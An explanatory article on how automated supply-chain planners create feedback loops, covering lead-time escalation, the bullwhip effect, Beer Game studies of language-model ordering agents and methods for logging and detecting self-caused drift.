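A planner can slow down the fastest route by choosing it. Suppose a company sends 100 trucks a day to a port with north and south gates, each with its own access road. The northern trip takes 60 minutes plus one minute for each company truck that uses it, and the southern trip takes 90 minutes plus one minute per truck. The company starts by sending 50 trucks each way, so the trips take 110 and 140 minutes.

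The planner sends every truck to whichever gate had the shorter time when the company last used it:

| Day | Trucks north | Trucks south | Latest northern time | Latest southern time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 110 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 160 | 140 (from day 1) |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 160 (from day 2) | 190 |
| 4 and later | 100 | 0 | 160 | 190 (from day 3) |

From day 4 the planner predicts 160 minutes for the northern trip and is right every time. It avoids the southern route because of a delay that the company's own trucks caused. A single truck sent south would arrive in 91 minutes. With 65 trucks going north and 35 south, every trip would take 125 minutes.

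One trial truck a day would reveal the mistake, but the planner could then overcorrect. After recording 91 minutes in the south, it would send nearly every truck there and leave the north almost empty the next day. A trial on an empty route doesn't measure how long the route takes when it is full, so the planner should move a few trucks at a time. If it shifts five a day towards the faster gate, it reaches the 65–35 split in a week. It can also use these days to estimate how each route's time depends on the number of trucks. The company could then find that sending 57 or 58 trucks north gives a slightly lower average of about 124 minutes.

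This feedback matters only where the company's own traffic takes up much of the capacity. A hundred trucks won't slow a motorway much, but they can overwhelm a port gate or a small carrier, and a few dozen robots can block a warehouse aisle.

### How often to update, and what to keep trying

An order released under a new planned lead time takes that long to finish. If the lead time is about 4 weeks, a planner that updates it weekly can raise it several times before the first order affected by the original change is complete. Thürer and colleagues cite Bendul and Knollmann, who identify this mismatch between delay and update frequency as the main trigger of the syndrome. The update interval should therefore be longer than the lead time, and longer still if the plant has little spare capacity to work off a surge.

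Smoothing makes each update smaller. Thürer and colleagues, like Selçuk and colleagues before them, used exponential smoothing:

new planned lead time = α × latest realized lead time + (1 − α) × old planned lead time

A planner with a low α reacts slowly. If the realized lead time jumps from 4 weeks to 6, an α of 0.9 raises the planned figure to 5.8 and an α of 0.1 raises it to 4.2. But if the planner adds a 10% margin to the latest lead time before smoothing, smoothing only delays the growth in lead times. In the fully loaded plant described earlier, the lead time doubles after about 8 updates with an α of 0.9 and after about 70 with an α of 0.1. Slower growth gives staff more time to notice the problem, but may also be easier to overlook.

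A cap on work in progress stops the escalation. If the plant never has more than 450 units in progress and finishes 100 a week, its average lead time can't exceed 4.5 weeks, whatever the planner assumes. A cap suits goods made for stock. For goods made to order, Thürer and colleagues question its value and recommend setting a minimum planned lead time, because keeping machines supplied with work mattered more in their simulation than limiting the workload.

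To choose the cap, a company needs to know how output depends on workload, a relationship researchers call a clearing function. If the plant in the example finishes 100 units a week with either 400 or 500 in progress, but only 80 with 200 in progress, the cap should be above 200 and no higher than 400. A planner that learns this relationship avoids the original trap, because assuming a longer lead time doesn't change the plant's capacity. Uzsoy reports that clearing functions at first worked poorly for plants making many products, a problem researchers have largely but not completely solved. He and Albey also found that fixed fractional lead times can work about as well if the company uses a simulation to search for the most profitable values.

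Simply moving the updates into a simulator is less reliable. Some planning methods alternate between choosing releases for a given lead time and simulating the lead time that results. Uzsoy explains that these methods can converge to different answers depending on where they start and don't meet the theoretical conditions for guaranteed convergence.

Companies also have reasons unrelated to prediction for keeping planned lead times fixed. Fransoo (2025), in *Planned Lead Times in the Age of Ubiquitous Information and Unlimited Computation*, points out that planned lead times serve as targets and contract terms. When an order looks likely to miss its planned date, staff call the supplier and try to speed it up. If the planner extends the date instead, nobody calls. Fransoo suggests this may be why automatic updating "has not been very successful in practice". A company can still use live data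 to warn staff about a late order without changing the lead time for every future one.

The company has to decide how many trial shipments it can afford to give carriers it has dropped. Suppose it sends 20 shipments a week on one route, its current carrier is late 15% of the time, and a late shipment costs 200. Ten trials with a carrier that is late 40% of the time would cost an extra 10 × 0.25 × 200 = 500. If the carrier is late only 10% of the time, switching to it would save 20 × 0.05 × 200 = 200 a week. If the company readmits any carrier with at most two late shipments in ten trials, it has a 93% chance of readmitting the carrier that is late 10% of the time and a 17% chance of readmitting the one that is late 40% of the time.

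Ten trials are enough to identify most bad carriers but not to rank good ones. It takes nearly 700 shipments with each carrier to reliably distinguish one that is late 10% of the time from one that is late 15% of the time. A readmitted carrier should therefore start with a modest share of the traffic and build a record. Staff should also pick the trials at random from all shipments that can tolerate a delay, because a carrier that receives only the easiest loads will look better than it is. At one trial a week, a carrier that is still bad costs the company an average of 50 a week, and the company can reconsider its decision every ten weeks.

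## How planners amplify each other's errors along a supply chain

When a shop's planner orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler's planner records the order as demand and uses that record to decide what to order from a factory. The factory's planner therefore learns from a number that two other planners have already changed. If the shop's planner overreacted to a busy week, the wholesaler's data can't show that customers wanted less than the shop ordered.

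Order swings tend to grow from the shop back towards the factory, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang traced it to four causes in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997). Order batching is the simplest. A shop that sells exactly 100 units every week but orders every four weeks sends its wholesaler weekly orders of 400, 0, 0 and 0. These orders have a standard deviation of 173 units, even though demand never varies. Price changes work similarly, because a planner that stocks up during a discount orders little for weeks afterwards.

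Rationing can create a runaway loop. Suppose two shops each need 300 units from a factory that has only 500, and the factory divides the units in proportion to the shops' orders. Each shop gets 250, or 83% of its order. A planner that learns this fill rate orders 300 / 0.83 = 360 next time. If both planners do this, the factory receives orders for 720 units and fills 69% of them. The planners then order 432 each, then 518, and so on, although their customers still want 300, and orders collapse when the factory catches up.

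The remaining cause is forecast updating, which matters most for a planner that retrains.

### Why learning from fewer weeks enlarges the swings

Suppose the shop's planner forecasts weekly demand as the average of the last p weeks. Its target is the base-stock level from earlier, which is L weeks of forecast demand plus a fixed safety stock. With a three-week lead time and weekly orders, L is 4.

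Each week the planner replaces what customers took and moves its stock to the new target. The forecast changes because the newest week enters the average and the oldest one leaves it, so:

order = newest demand + (L / p) × (newest demand − demand p weeks earlier)

If demand is independent from week to week, it follows that:

order variance / demand variance = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, Chen, Drezner, Ryan and Simchi-Levi (2000) proved a lower bound on the ratio of order variance to demand variance for a planner that uses moving averages. The ratio can exceed this bound because a real planner also re-estimates its safety stock. With a lead time (L) of four weeks, the bound is 2.5 for an eight-week window and 5 for a four-week window. If weekly demand has a standard deviation of 20, the standard deviation of the shop's orders is at least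 31.6 with the eight-week window and at least 44.7 with the four-week window.

The swings grow quickly when several planners use the same method. Suppose customers want 100 units every week except one, when they want 120. Each planner below uses a four-week window and an L of 4, and each sees only the orders it receives:

| Week | Customers want | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory starts |
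|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 140 | 180 | 260 |
| 2–4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 20 | −140 |
| 6–8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 220 |

Customers wanted 20 extra units, and the factory started making 160 extra. Four weeks later, the busy week drops out of the shop's average, and the same formula gives a factory production figure of −140 units. A real factory would stop production and still have too much stock. With eight-week averaging windows, the orders in week 1 would be 130, 145 and 168.

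When demand varies randomly every week, by the formula, the variance of factory starts is 245 times that of customer demand with four-week windows and 24 times with eight-week windows. If all three planners forecast from the shop's customer demand instead of from incoming orders, the four-week figure falls from 245 to 25. Longer windows and shared demand data therefore both reduce the swings, but a planner with a long window responds more slowly when demand really changes. A planner that keeps raising its planned lead time increases L and makes the swings worse.

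### The Beer Game

People produce a bullwhip effect even when none of the four causes is present. Researchers usually study this with the Beer Game, a simulation that grew out of Jay Forrester's work on production swings. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they decide only how much to order from the next company up the chain or, for the factory, how much to brew. Players can't communicate, and only the retailer sees customer demand.

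In the version described below, each case in stock costs 0.50 a week and each case owed to a customer costs 1.00. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the delivery takes another two weeks. Customers want 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that, and this one change is enough to cause large swings upstream.

According to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026), Sterman explained in 1989 that the bullwhip effect arises because players don't fully count the goods they have already ordered. Someone who is 20 cases short orders 20, sees the same shortage next week because nothing has arrived, and orders 20 more. Croson and Donohue later removed the four operational causes and told players the distribution of customer demand, but the bullwhip effect remained. Sharing inventory data reduced the effect but did not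 eliminate it, according to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025).

Language models make the same mistake. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran the game with DeepSeek and GPT models under known, stable demand. Order variance rose by 74% to 82% along the chain. The median variance of the models' orders was between 12 and 23, while the medians for two groups of human players were 20 and 31. The human averages were far higher because a few teams lost control of their orders. Sharing inventory information reduced order variance for every type of agent.

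A company that upgrades only its own planner may make the rest of the chain worse off. In *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (2026), Jiang and colleagues gave one upstream company a stronger DeepSeek model. That company's costs fell, but the whole chain's costs rose. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (2026), they gave stronger models to two companies that also shared information, while the rest of the chain used weak models. Order variance fell to about the level of a chain with only stronger models. Sharing between two neighbors also worked about as well as sharing with everyone, which is encouraging for companies that won't open their records to the whole chain.

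### Language models against student teams

The most detailed test of reliability comes from Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*. They put a separate copy of the same language model in charge of each company and compared the results with games played by more than 100 Georgia Tech students. The student teams' costs averaged 3,207 over 20 weeks. The best AI setup averaged 652, which is 80% lower. It used a small open model, an order budget and shared data on customer demand. (Long and colleagues call this model Qwen-3 4B in most of the paper but Qwen2.5 3B in their 20-week results.)

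The 80% figure makes the typical student team look worse than it was, because a few very costly games raised the average, even after Long and colleagues excluded a team with costs of 208,920. The median team's costs were 1,735, and the best AI setup's were 62% lower. The best student team had costs of 695.5, nearly as low as the AI's.

The choice of model mattered most. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. The team noted in its earlier article, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, that the newer models often used an order-up-to policy like the one described near the start. Telling every agent the current week's customer demand lowered costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 7% for the Qwen model. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone.

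Students are a weak benchmark because a company is more likely to be replacing an ordering formula than a student. Joo and colleagues compared four much newer models with an order-up-to formula in a 40-day game. In normal conditions, the chain run by GPT-6.1 Terra cost 4% more than the one run by the formula, compared with 16% more for GPT-6.2 Sol, 44% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. All four still cost less than a rule that imitates human players. The formula had an advantage because demand was stable with a known distribution, and the researchers set the models to use little reasoning. Even so, a company with steady demand and a well-tuned formula has little reason to expect savings from replacing the formula.

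### Identical games, different orders

Average costs also don't show how much the same model's results vary between runs. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times with the same customers, instructions and starting stock. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst run. Llama 4 Maverick's averaged 4,026 and reached 8,912. The Qwen model's averaged 1,585 and never exceeded 2,847. The standard deviation was 45% of the mean for GPT-5 mini, 52% for Llama and 26% for Qwen.

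The retailer's orders varied little from run to run, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The differences also grew over the weeks, because an unusual order changes the stock and deliveries that later orders depend on. Long and colleagues call this growth in run-to-run variation, up the chain and over time, the agent bullwhip.

To separate the planners' inconsistency from ordinary variation in demand, they divide the variance of an order into two parts:

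total order variance = variance caused by demand + average variance between runs with the same demand

They call the upstream growth of the second part the decision bullwhip. When they held customer demand at exactly 4 cases a week, orders still varied widely between runs, so changes in demand couldn't have been the cause.

Small inconsistencies can cause large ones upstream. In the mathematical model that Long and colleagues use, each planner makes a random error in its target stock. An error of 10 units adds 10 to this week's order and removes 10 from next week's, and both changes affect the next company's forecast. Suppose a target covers four weeks, each forecast gives the newest order a weight of 0.1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5. Orders at the fourth company then have a standard deviation of at least 27, even if customers want the same amount every week.

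A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the model several times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, but orders still differed between runs and some were still extreme. They attribute this to the models' lack of a sound ordering policy. The models overreacted to backlogs and ignored goods in transit, and more answers from the same model repeat those mistakes.

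Systematic mistakes explain high costs better than they explain differences between runs, since a planner that always made the same mistake would be consistent. Close votes probably explain some of the remaining differences. If a model answers "20 cases" 52% of the time and "60 cases" 48% of the time, a vote among 100 answers produces 60 about a third of the time, and the companies upstream then amplify the difference.

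Newer models haven't solved the problem. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested small versions of DeepSeek, GLM and GPT-6 in a game with a chain of four companies, where unmet demand was lost. At the top of the chain, order variance averaged 13 to 179 times the variance of customer demand. The models often ordered nothing for a few weeks and then placed a large order, although the game had no fixed cost per order to make batching worthwhile. A simple rule of ordering exactly what the customer had ordered caused almost no amplification under normal conditions and left no customer short.

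Amar also repeated games with identical demand. In one case, the supplier's ratio was 8.0 in the first run and 134.2 in the second. The averages are rough because Amar compared only three demand sequences per condition, but the reruns are direct evidence that a manager can learn very little about a planner from one successful trial.

In the first round, the simulation recorded some orders of zero that the models hadn't chosen, because the connection to a model had failed or its answer had been cut off. This happened in 22 of 288 DeepSeek calls. To the next company up the chain, such a failure looks the same as a drop in demand, so companies should log a missing answer separately from a recommendation to order nothing.

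### Training the planners together or limiting their orders

Long and colleagues tested two remedies that worked better than voting. The first was an order budget, a fixed limit on how much each agent could spend during the game. The second was further training by reinforcement learning. The software played groups of simulated games and adjusted the model towards orders that led to lower costs than comparable orders in the same group. Training used random demand, and the researchers then tested the model on the standard step in demand from 4 cases to 8.

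These are the results for the Qwen model over 30 runs:

| Remedy | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as share of mean | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% | None |
| Order budget | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% | A reasonable estimate of total demand |
| Joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% | Cost data from all four companies and a model that can be retrained |

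Training lowered costs more than a budget did, though both made costs about equally consistent. Adding a budget to the trained model improved results only slightly further.

The training could reward agents for the whole chain's costs or for their own. The best version rewarded each order according to the later costs of the company that placed it. It trained a single model on the experience of all four companies, so the model had practice at every position in the chain. When Long and colleagues instead trained four separate models, each on one company's costs, the chain did worse than with no training, and extreme orders continued. Both versions rewarded companies for their own costs, so the shared experience probably made the difference.

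This result is awkward for real supply chains, where the retailer and its suppliers usually keep their cost data private and retrain their planners separately. A group that owns its factories, warehouses and shops could train one model on records from all of them. Most companies would need an agreement to pool data first, and users can't retrain some leading models in this way.

A budget needs no such agreement, but somebody has to set it. Long and colleagues let each agent spend enough to buy 368 cases, twice the 184 that customers wanted over the 25 weeks. The researchers knew total demand in advance, whereas a company has to forecast it. If the forecast is too low, the budget may block orders during a real surge in demand. A single budget for the whole period also leaves an agent that over-orders early with too little to spend later. Weekly limits would avoid this, though they might prevent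 the planner from restocking after a long disruption.

Order limits do little to prevent large swings if they rarely apply. In Amar's game, no company could order more than 60 units at once or spend cash it didn't have. Customers wanted about 12 units a period, so the cap allowed orders of five times normal demand. The software blocked at most 7 of each model's 288 decisions, and large swings continued. Companies could require a person to approve orders above a lower threshold, which would leave room for genuine surges in demand.

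### When every planner reacts to the same warning

Planners can also amplify each other's errors by responding to the same news. Joo and colleagues placed a port between an importer and an overseas factory and told all four companies that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing it for three days. A later update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%.

Only the importer gets its goods through the port, so it has the best reason to hold extra stock. When a formula set the orders, a modest increase in the importer's stock alone lowered the chain's expected cost by 6.3, or about 1%. When all four companies added stock equal to the importer's expected loss of supply, the expected cost rose by 62.8. The retailer and wholesaler drew goods away from the importer just before it needed them, and the factory couldn't fill all the extra orders in time.

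Most of the language models reacted this way. When the update pointed towards a closure, the formula with a full-size buffer at the importer ordered 14 extra units across the chain. GPT-6.1 Terra ordered 12.5 extra, but the other three models ordered between 25.7 and 46.8, including stock for the retailer and wholesaler. The warning raised the average cost of every language model's chain, by 17 for Terra and 169 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The increase was statistically clear only for the two Claude models, which did worse with the warning on all ten demand sequences.

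Each planner's explanation for its extra order sounded sensible. A buyer at the retailer who read its planner's explanation would probably have approved the order, because the damage shows up only in the combined orders of four companies.

### Planners that act on their own mistaken notes

Some agents rely on notes from earlier decisions, so one misunderstanding can lead to a series of bad orders. Suppose an agent orders 200 units and writes, "Delivery arrives Thursday, no order needed on Friday." The truck is late. If the agent reads the note on Friday without checking the stock record, it orders nothing and the shelf stays empty. It may then write, "Sales were weak this weekend," and order less because of that note. The wholesaler's planner then lowers its own forecast in response to the smaller order.

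*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could run a simulated vending machine for a long time. Each task was easy, but the agents often performed worse as the run went on. Their mistakes included misreading delivery schedules and forgetting orders they had placed.

The current version, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a full year. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries may arrive late or not at all, and customers may demand refunds. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that agents can write notes and set reminders, which they need because the system removes older messages when the conversation gets too long. On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finishes the year with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn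 about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

The best model therefore earns about a quarter of that estimate. The score combines negotiation, pricing and stock control, so it doesn't separately measure the money agents lose through mistaken notes. A company can reduce this risk by making the agent check stock and deliveries in the company's own records before each order. It should also store the date and source of every note, so a buyer can tell a confirmed delivery from an expected one.

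### What simulated chains leave out

Contracts can make real order swings smaller or larger than simulated ones. Some limit how much a customer can change its order at short notice, which dampens the swings. Others set minimum order sizes or offer volume discounts, which encourage batching and so widen the swings. The Beer Game has no such contract terms, and its suppliers accept any order without question. A real salesperson who receives an order ten times the usual size will probably call to check it.

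Real suppliers have more than one customer. If a hundred shops make unrelated errors, many cancel out before they reach the factory, but if all the shops use the same planner and respond to the same warning, their errors add up. A chain with one company at each stage can't show either effect. Long and colleagues cite field research by Cachon, Randall and Schmidt that found large differences in the bullwhip effect between operating environments, so a ratio measured in a game is a poor estimate for a particular company.

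Tests with real money are only beginning. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents run real businesses of their own design. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses in the first test lost money over that period. The test was too short to show much about replenishment, which depends on many rounds of ordering and delivery.

The games' largest omission is retraining. They last between 12 and 48 rounds, and the models don't change during play. In a real chain, each company would refit its planner on months of orders that its customers' planners had distorted. Suppose the shop's four-week window raises the standard deviation of its orders from 20 to 44.7. A wholesaler with immediate deliveries and the same critical fractile would learn to hold 30 units of safety stock instead of 13.5. The wholesaler would need the extra stock because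 the shop's orders really do vary that much, but it could retrain for years without discovering that demand from the shop's customers varies less.

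## Monitoring for drift that the planner causes itself

A planner's forecasts can become more accurate while its orders get worse, because the company scores the forecasts against sales that the orders limited. In the sold-out loop described earlier, a manager who watched only forecast error would have seen steady improvement as the shop's stock drifted down from 113.5 units to 99.6. By the end, the typical error of a forecast of average sales had fallen by 27%, while the cost of shortages and leftovers had risen by 27%.

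Many companies will have to build better monitoring themselves. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites a survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools for machine learning or only custom-built ones.

### What to log for every decision

Each order needs one record that the company never overwrites. For the earlier week in which customers wanted 130 units and the shop had 114, it might look like this:

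| Field | Example | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner version | Version 12 | To match each version with the sales it influenced |
| Inputs | 24 units on the shelf, target 114, price, display size | To rerun the decision and find wrong inputs |
| Recommendation | 90 units | To judge the planner separately from the buyer |
| Executed order | 90 units | To know how much the company really ordered |
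| Stockout flag, with the time | Yes, Sunday morning | To avoid reading 114 sales as demand of 114 |
| Outcome | 114 sold, delivered the same morning | To compare the result with the forecast and the planned lead time |

The log must record the input figures the planner used at the time, even if somebody corrects them later. It should also include the forecast, because otherwise a company can't measure how the forecast affected sales.

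Even a complete log may not be enough to tell whether the planner's decisions affected sales. Suppose the planner always gives large displays to items that sold well last year, and those items sell well again. The displays may have helped, or the items may just be popular. The company can't tell which, because no popular item got a small display. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove a general version of this problem in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. They show that when a model's inputs completely determine its predictions, recording both is not enough to identify the effect of the predictions.

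They also describe situations in which the effect can be identified. The clearest is when predictions contain some randomness, so similar items get different treatment by chance. Another is when predictions take only a few values, which is common in supply chains because goods come in cases. If a case holds 50 units and the planner rounds to the nearest case, an item that needs 74 units gets one case and an item that needs 76 gets two. Because the two items are nearly identical, a large difference in their sales probably comes from the difference in order size.

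### Five indicators and their false alarms

A company can calculate five useful indicators from this log:

| Indicator | Formula | Warning sign | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockout rate | weeks with a stockout / all weeks | Well above 1 minus the critical fractile | Late deliveries, a holiday rush |
| Forecast bias in weeks without stockouts | average of (forecast − sales) in those weeks | Far from the value expected at that stock level | A correct forecast, which looks too high |
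| Order swings | variance of orders / variance of sales | A rise after retraining | Larger cases, less frequent orders |
| Lead time gap | planned − realized lead time | Near zero while both lead times rise | A seasonal backlog at the supplier |
| Tracking signal | sum of (sales − forecast) / mean absolute error | Beyond a set limit, such as 4 or −4 | Chance, if the sum covers many weeks |

The stockout rate is the best single check on the sold-out loop. The item in the example should run out in 25% of weeks, or about 3 weeks in 12. If an alarm goes off when an item runs out in 6 or more of 12 weeks, a healthy item triggers it about 5% of the time, and an item that has drifted to 99.6 units triggers it about 64% of the time. A chain with 10,000 healthy items would get more than 500 false alarms every 12 weeks, so staff should look first for whole product groups that run out too often. They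 also need the phantom stock test described earlier, because an empty shelf that the system records as full doesn't count as a stockout.

Forecast bias is easy to misread when it is measured only in weeks without stockouts. At a stock level of 113.5, sales in those weeks average 91.5, so a correct forecast of 100 looks 8.5 too high. The drifted planner's forecast of 91.8 looks 8.0 too high but is actually 8.2 too low. A buyer who trusted these figures would cut both forecasts.

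The company can avoid the problem by choosing weeks by their opening stock instead of by whether the item sold out. Suppose an early delivery or a supplier minimum sometimes leaves the shop with 133 units at the start of a week. Sales in all those weeks, including the few that sell out, average 99.6, so the drifted forecast looks 7.8 too low. This comparison is valid only if the extra stock arrived for a reason unrelated to demand, which rules out weeks when the shop stocked up for a holiday.

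To monitor order swings, the company should calculate the ratio for both recommendations and executed orders. If only the executed orders swing, the buyers are responsible. The ratio will also jump when a shop moves from weekly to monthly ordering, even if its planner hasn't changed.

A gap of zero between planned and realized lead times can be a bad sign. In the fully loaded plant described earlier, the gap closed after the planned lead time rose from 4 weeks to 5, but work in progress grew by 100 units. Staff should plot both lead times and work in progress. If the planned lead time rises first and the realized one follows, the planner is a likely cause, but if the realized one rises first, a supplier's problem is more likely.

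The tracking signal is the oldest of these tools and is built into ordinary planning software. According to SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model*, the system divides the total forecast error by the mean absolute deviation and compares the result with a limit set for each article. If sales differ from the forecast by +10, −5, +12, +8, +15 and +10 over six weeks, the total is 50, the average absolute error is 10 and the signal is 5. This exceeds a limit of 4, so somebody should review the forecast.

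This works well when customers change their habits, but in the sold-out loop it can make matters worse. After the first retraining, the planner forecasts 97.0 and stocks 107.7, and the lower stock holds average sales to 95.3. The errors average −1.7, so their total tends to fall further below zero each week. The signal eventually indicates that the forecast is too high, and cutting the forecast in response would be the same change the loop would make next.

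The signal can also exceed its limit by chance, because random errors accumulate. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the signal for an unbiased forecast has about a 42% chance of being beyond the limit of 4 after 16 weeks. Companies should sum the errors over a short, fixed window or raise the limit as the window grows.

### Why ordinary drift detectors can't identify the cause

Data scientists have more elaborate tools for spotting change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains that most watch a model's error rate and raise an alarm when it gets significantly worse. The popular DDM method does this with a control chart. ADWIN compares older and newer data and raises an alarm when their averages differ. When outcomes arrive late, as they do with a long lead time, a company may have to watch the model's inputs or predictions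 instead.

These detectors are often wrong even when used as intended. In the simulated data streams of *What Changed?* (2026), ADWIN with its default settings had a false-alarm rate of 18% and missed 60% of the changes in one type of stream. DDM missed only 5% of changes but had a false-alarm rate of 65%.

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) points out that changes with different causes can look the same in the data. This is the main problem, and better detectors would not solve it. If a shop's average sales fall from 100 to 92, a competitor may have opened nearby or the planner may have stocked too little. A stockout flag helps separate these two explanations, but it can't show whether premium coffee is selling less because customers lost interest or because there is more cheap coffee beside it.

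The right response to drift depends on its cause. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) criticizes drift-detection research for showing whether something changed but not what to do about it, which leaves retraining as the implied answer. Retraining makes sense when the cause is external, such as a new competitor, but if the planner caused the drift, retraining on the same records continues the feedback loop. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) similarly notes that each update can introduce new drift, which then requires another update.

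### Estimating the feedback from three versions

The cheapest test for self-caused drift needs only the forecasts of three successive versions. In the recursion from the section on retraining, each change in the forecast is β times the previous change, where β is the strength of the feedback. Hardt therefore estimates it as:

β = (third forecast − second forecast) / (second forecast − first forecast)

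The display example produced forecasts of 150, 130 and 118. The changes are −20 and −12, so β = 12/20 = 0.6. The stable part is 130 − 0.6 × 150 = 40, and the forecasts will settle at 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100. The company can calculate this after two retrainings, before the drift finishes. If it trains with Hardt's penalty δ, it must multiply the ratio of the changes by 1 + δ to get β.

The same calculation works approximately for the sold-out loop. Its first three forecasts were 97.0, 95.3 and 94.2, which give a β of about 0.65 and a predicted end point of 92.2, compared with a true end point of 91.8.

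A changing market spoils the estimate, because the formula attributes every change in the forecast to feedback. Suppose β is really 0.6 but the stable part of demand changes before the third version:

| Stable part in the last round | Third forecast | Estimated β | What the company would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (no change) | 118 | 0.6 | The loop settles |
| 52 | 130 | 0 | There is no feedback |
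| 60 | 138 | −0.4 | The loop is self-defeating |
| 30 | 108 | 1.1 | The loop runs away |

Steady growth is just as misleading. An item with no feedback that sells 10 more units each round might have forecasts of 100, 110 and 120, which give an estimated β of 1. Hardt shows that when demand or the strength of the feedback varies over time, the ratio no longer isolates the feedback unless the company knows something about how they vary.

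Random noise causes a less obvious error. Once a planner has settled, its forecasts change only because each version learned from a different set of weeks. A forecast that is high by chance is usually followed by a lower one, so successive changes tend to have opposite signs. Averaged over many settled items, the formula gives about −0.5 when there is no feedback and −0.2 when β is 0.6. The test is therefore useful only when forecasts are still changing by much more than the noise, such as just after a launch.

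A company can avoid both problems by changing display stock at random. For example, it could add 20 units to each item's display in a randomly chosen half of a group of similar items. If sales per item rise by 12 units more in that half than in the other, β is 12/20 = 0.6. A change in the market affects both halves, so it cancels out. With 100 items in each half, weekly sales that vary independently with a standard deviation of 20, and four weeks of data, this estimates β to within about 0.14.

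### Changing predictions on purpose

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, developed the first detector specifically for drift that a model causes. They call it CheckerBoard detection because it alternates predictions in a fixed pattern, like the squares on a board. It tests whether a prediction changes which cases arrive later.

Suppose an online grocer's planner labels each delivery district "busy" or "quiet" and keeps more stock near the busy ones. Faster delivery might then attract more orders from those districts. The grocer could test this as follows:

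1. It sorts the districts into two groups and ignores the planner's own labels. For eight weeks it treats the first group as busy and the second as quiet, then it swaps them, and it keeps swapping.
2. For each eight-week trial, it compares the mix of orders at the start with the mix at the end.
3. It uses a statistical test to check whether a group's share of orders grows more when the grocer treats the group as busy.

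After the swap, the first group's share keeps rising if that group is simply becoming more popular, but the growth moves to the other group if the labels are responsible.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 runs for each setting. It detected more of the feedback in longer trials, because the feedback had more time to build up. It also reported feedback in 0% to 20% of runs that had none. Rates near 20% are much higher than they should be at the 1% significance level the researchers used, although they describe the range as low.

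No dataset with known self-caused drift existed, so they also added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect for water quality and loan applications, except when feedback was very weak. It failed completely for credit card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. Detection would be difficult for the same reason with a planner that almost never runs out of stock.

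CheckerBoard was also compared with ordinary drift detectors, including DDM and ADWIN. DDM failed in every scenario because it reacts only when a model's predictions get worse, and the feedback made them more accurate. ADWIN did better than CheckerBoard when paired with a model that caused drift, but it would have raised the same alarm if the drift had come from an outside change.

CheckerBoard requires the company to act on some predictions that it knows may be wrong, and to do so before the loop settles. Once the loop settles, the mix of cases stops changing, so there is no drift to detect even though the planner still influences its data. The test also becomes unreliable if outside changes come more often than the swaps.

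A newer method from the same group does not require waiting for drift. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) randomly assign each case one of two predictions and compare the outcomes. A company can do this before it deploys a planner. For example, shop staff could treat randomly chosen items as fast sellers and check whether they then sell faster.

Gower-Winter and Krempl also give a formula for the number of cases required. If the outcome occurs in 10% of cases under one prediction and 12% under the other, the formula gives about 1,900 cases for each prediction. With that many cases, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss a real effect of this size by chance about half the time. A company should plan for roughly twice as many.

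They tried the method on data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items on the page at random. Position affected clicks on men's clothing but had no detectable effect for women's. The men's effect was so small that the method detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 cases. Page position is a stand-in for a prediction, so the case study tests the statistics more than a real planner. It shows that a loop can exist but be too weak to find at a reasonable cost. Opposite effects can also cancel out, for example if a high forecast raises sales in one department and lowers them in another, so the company should test departments separately.

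### Comparing the planner with a holdout group

A holdout group is a set of randomly chosen items or stores that the company keeps on a fixed planning rule while the planner manages the rest. Both groups face the same weather, holidays and competitors, so a lasting difference between them comes from the planning.

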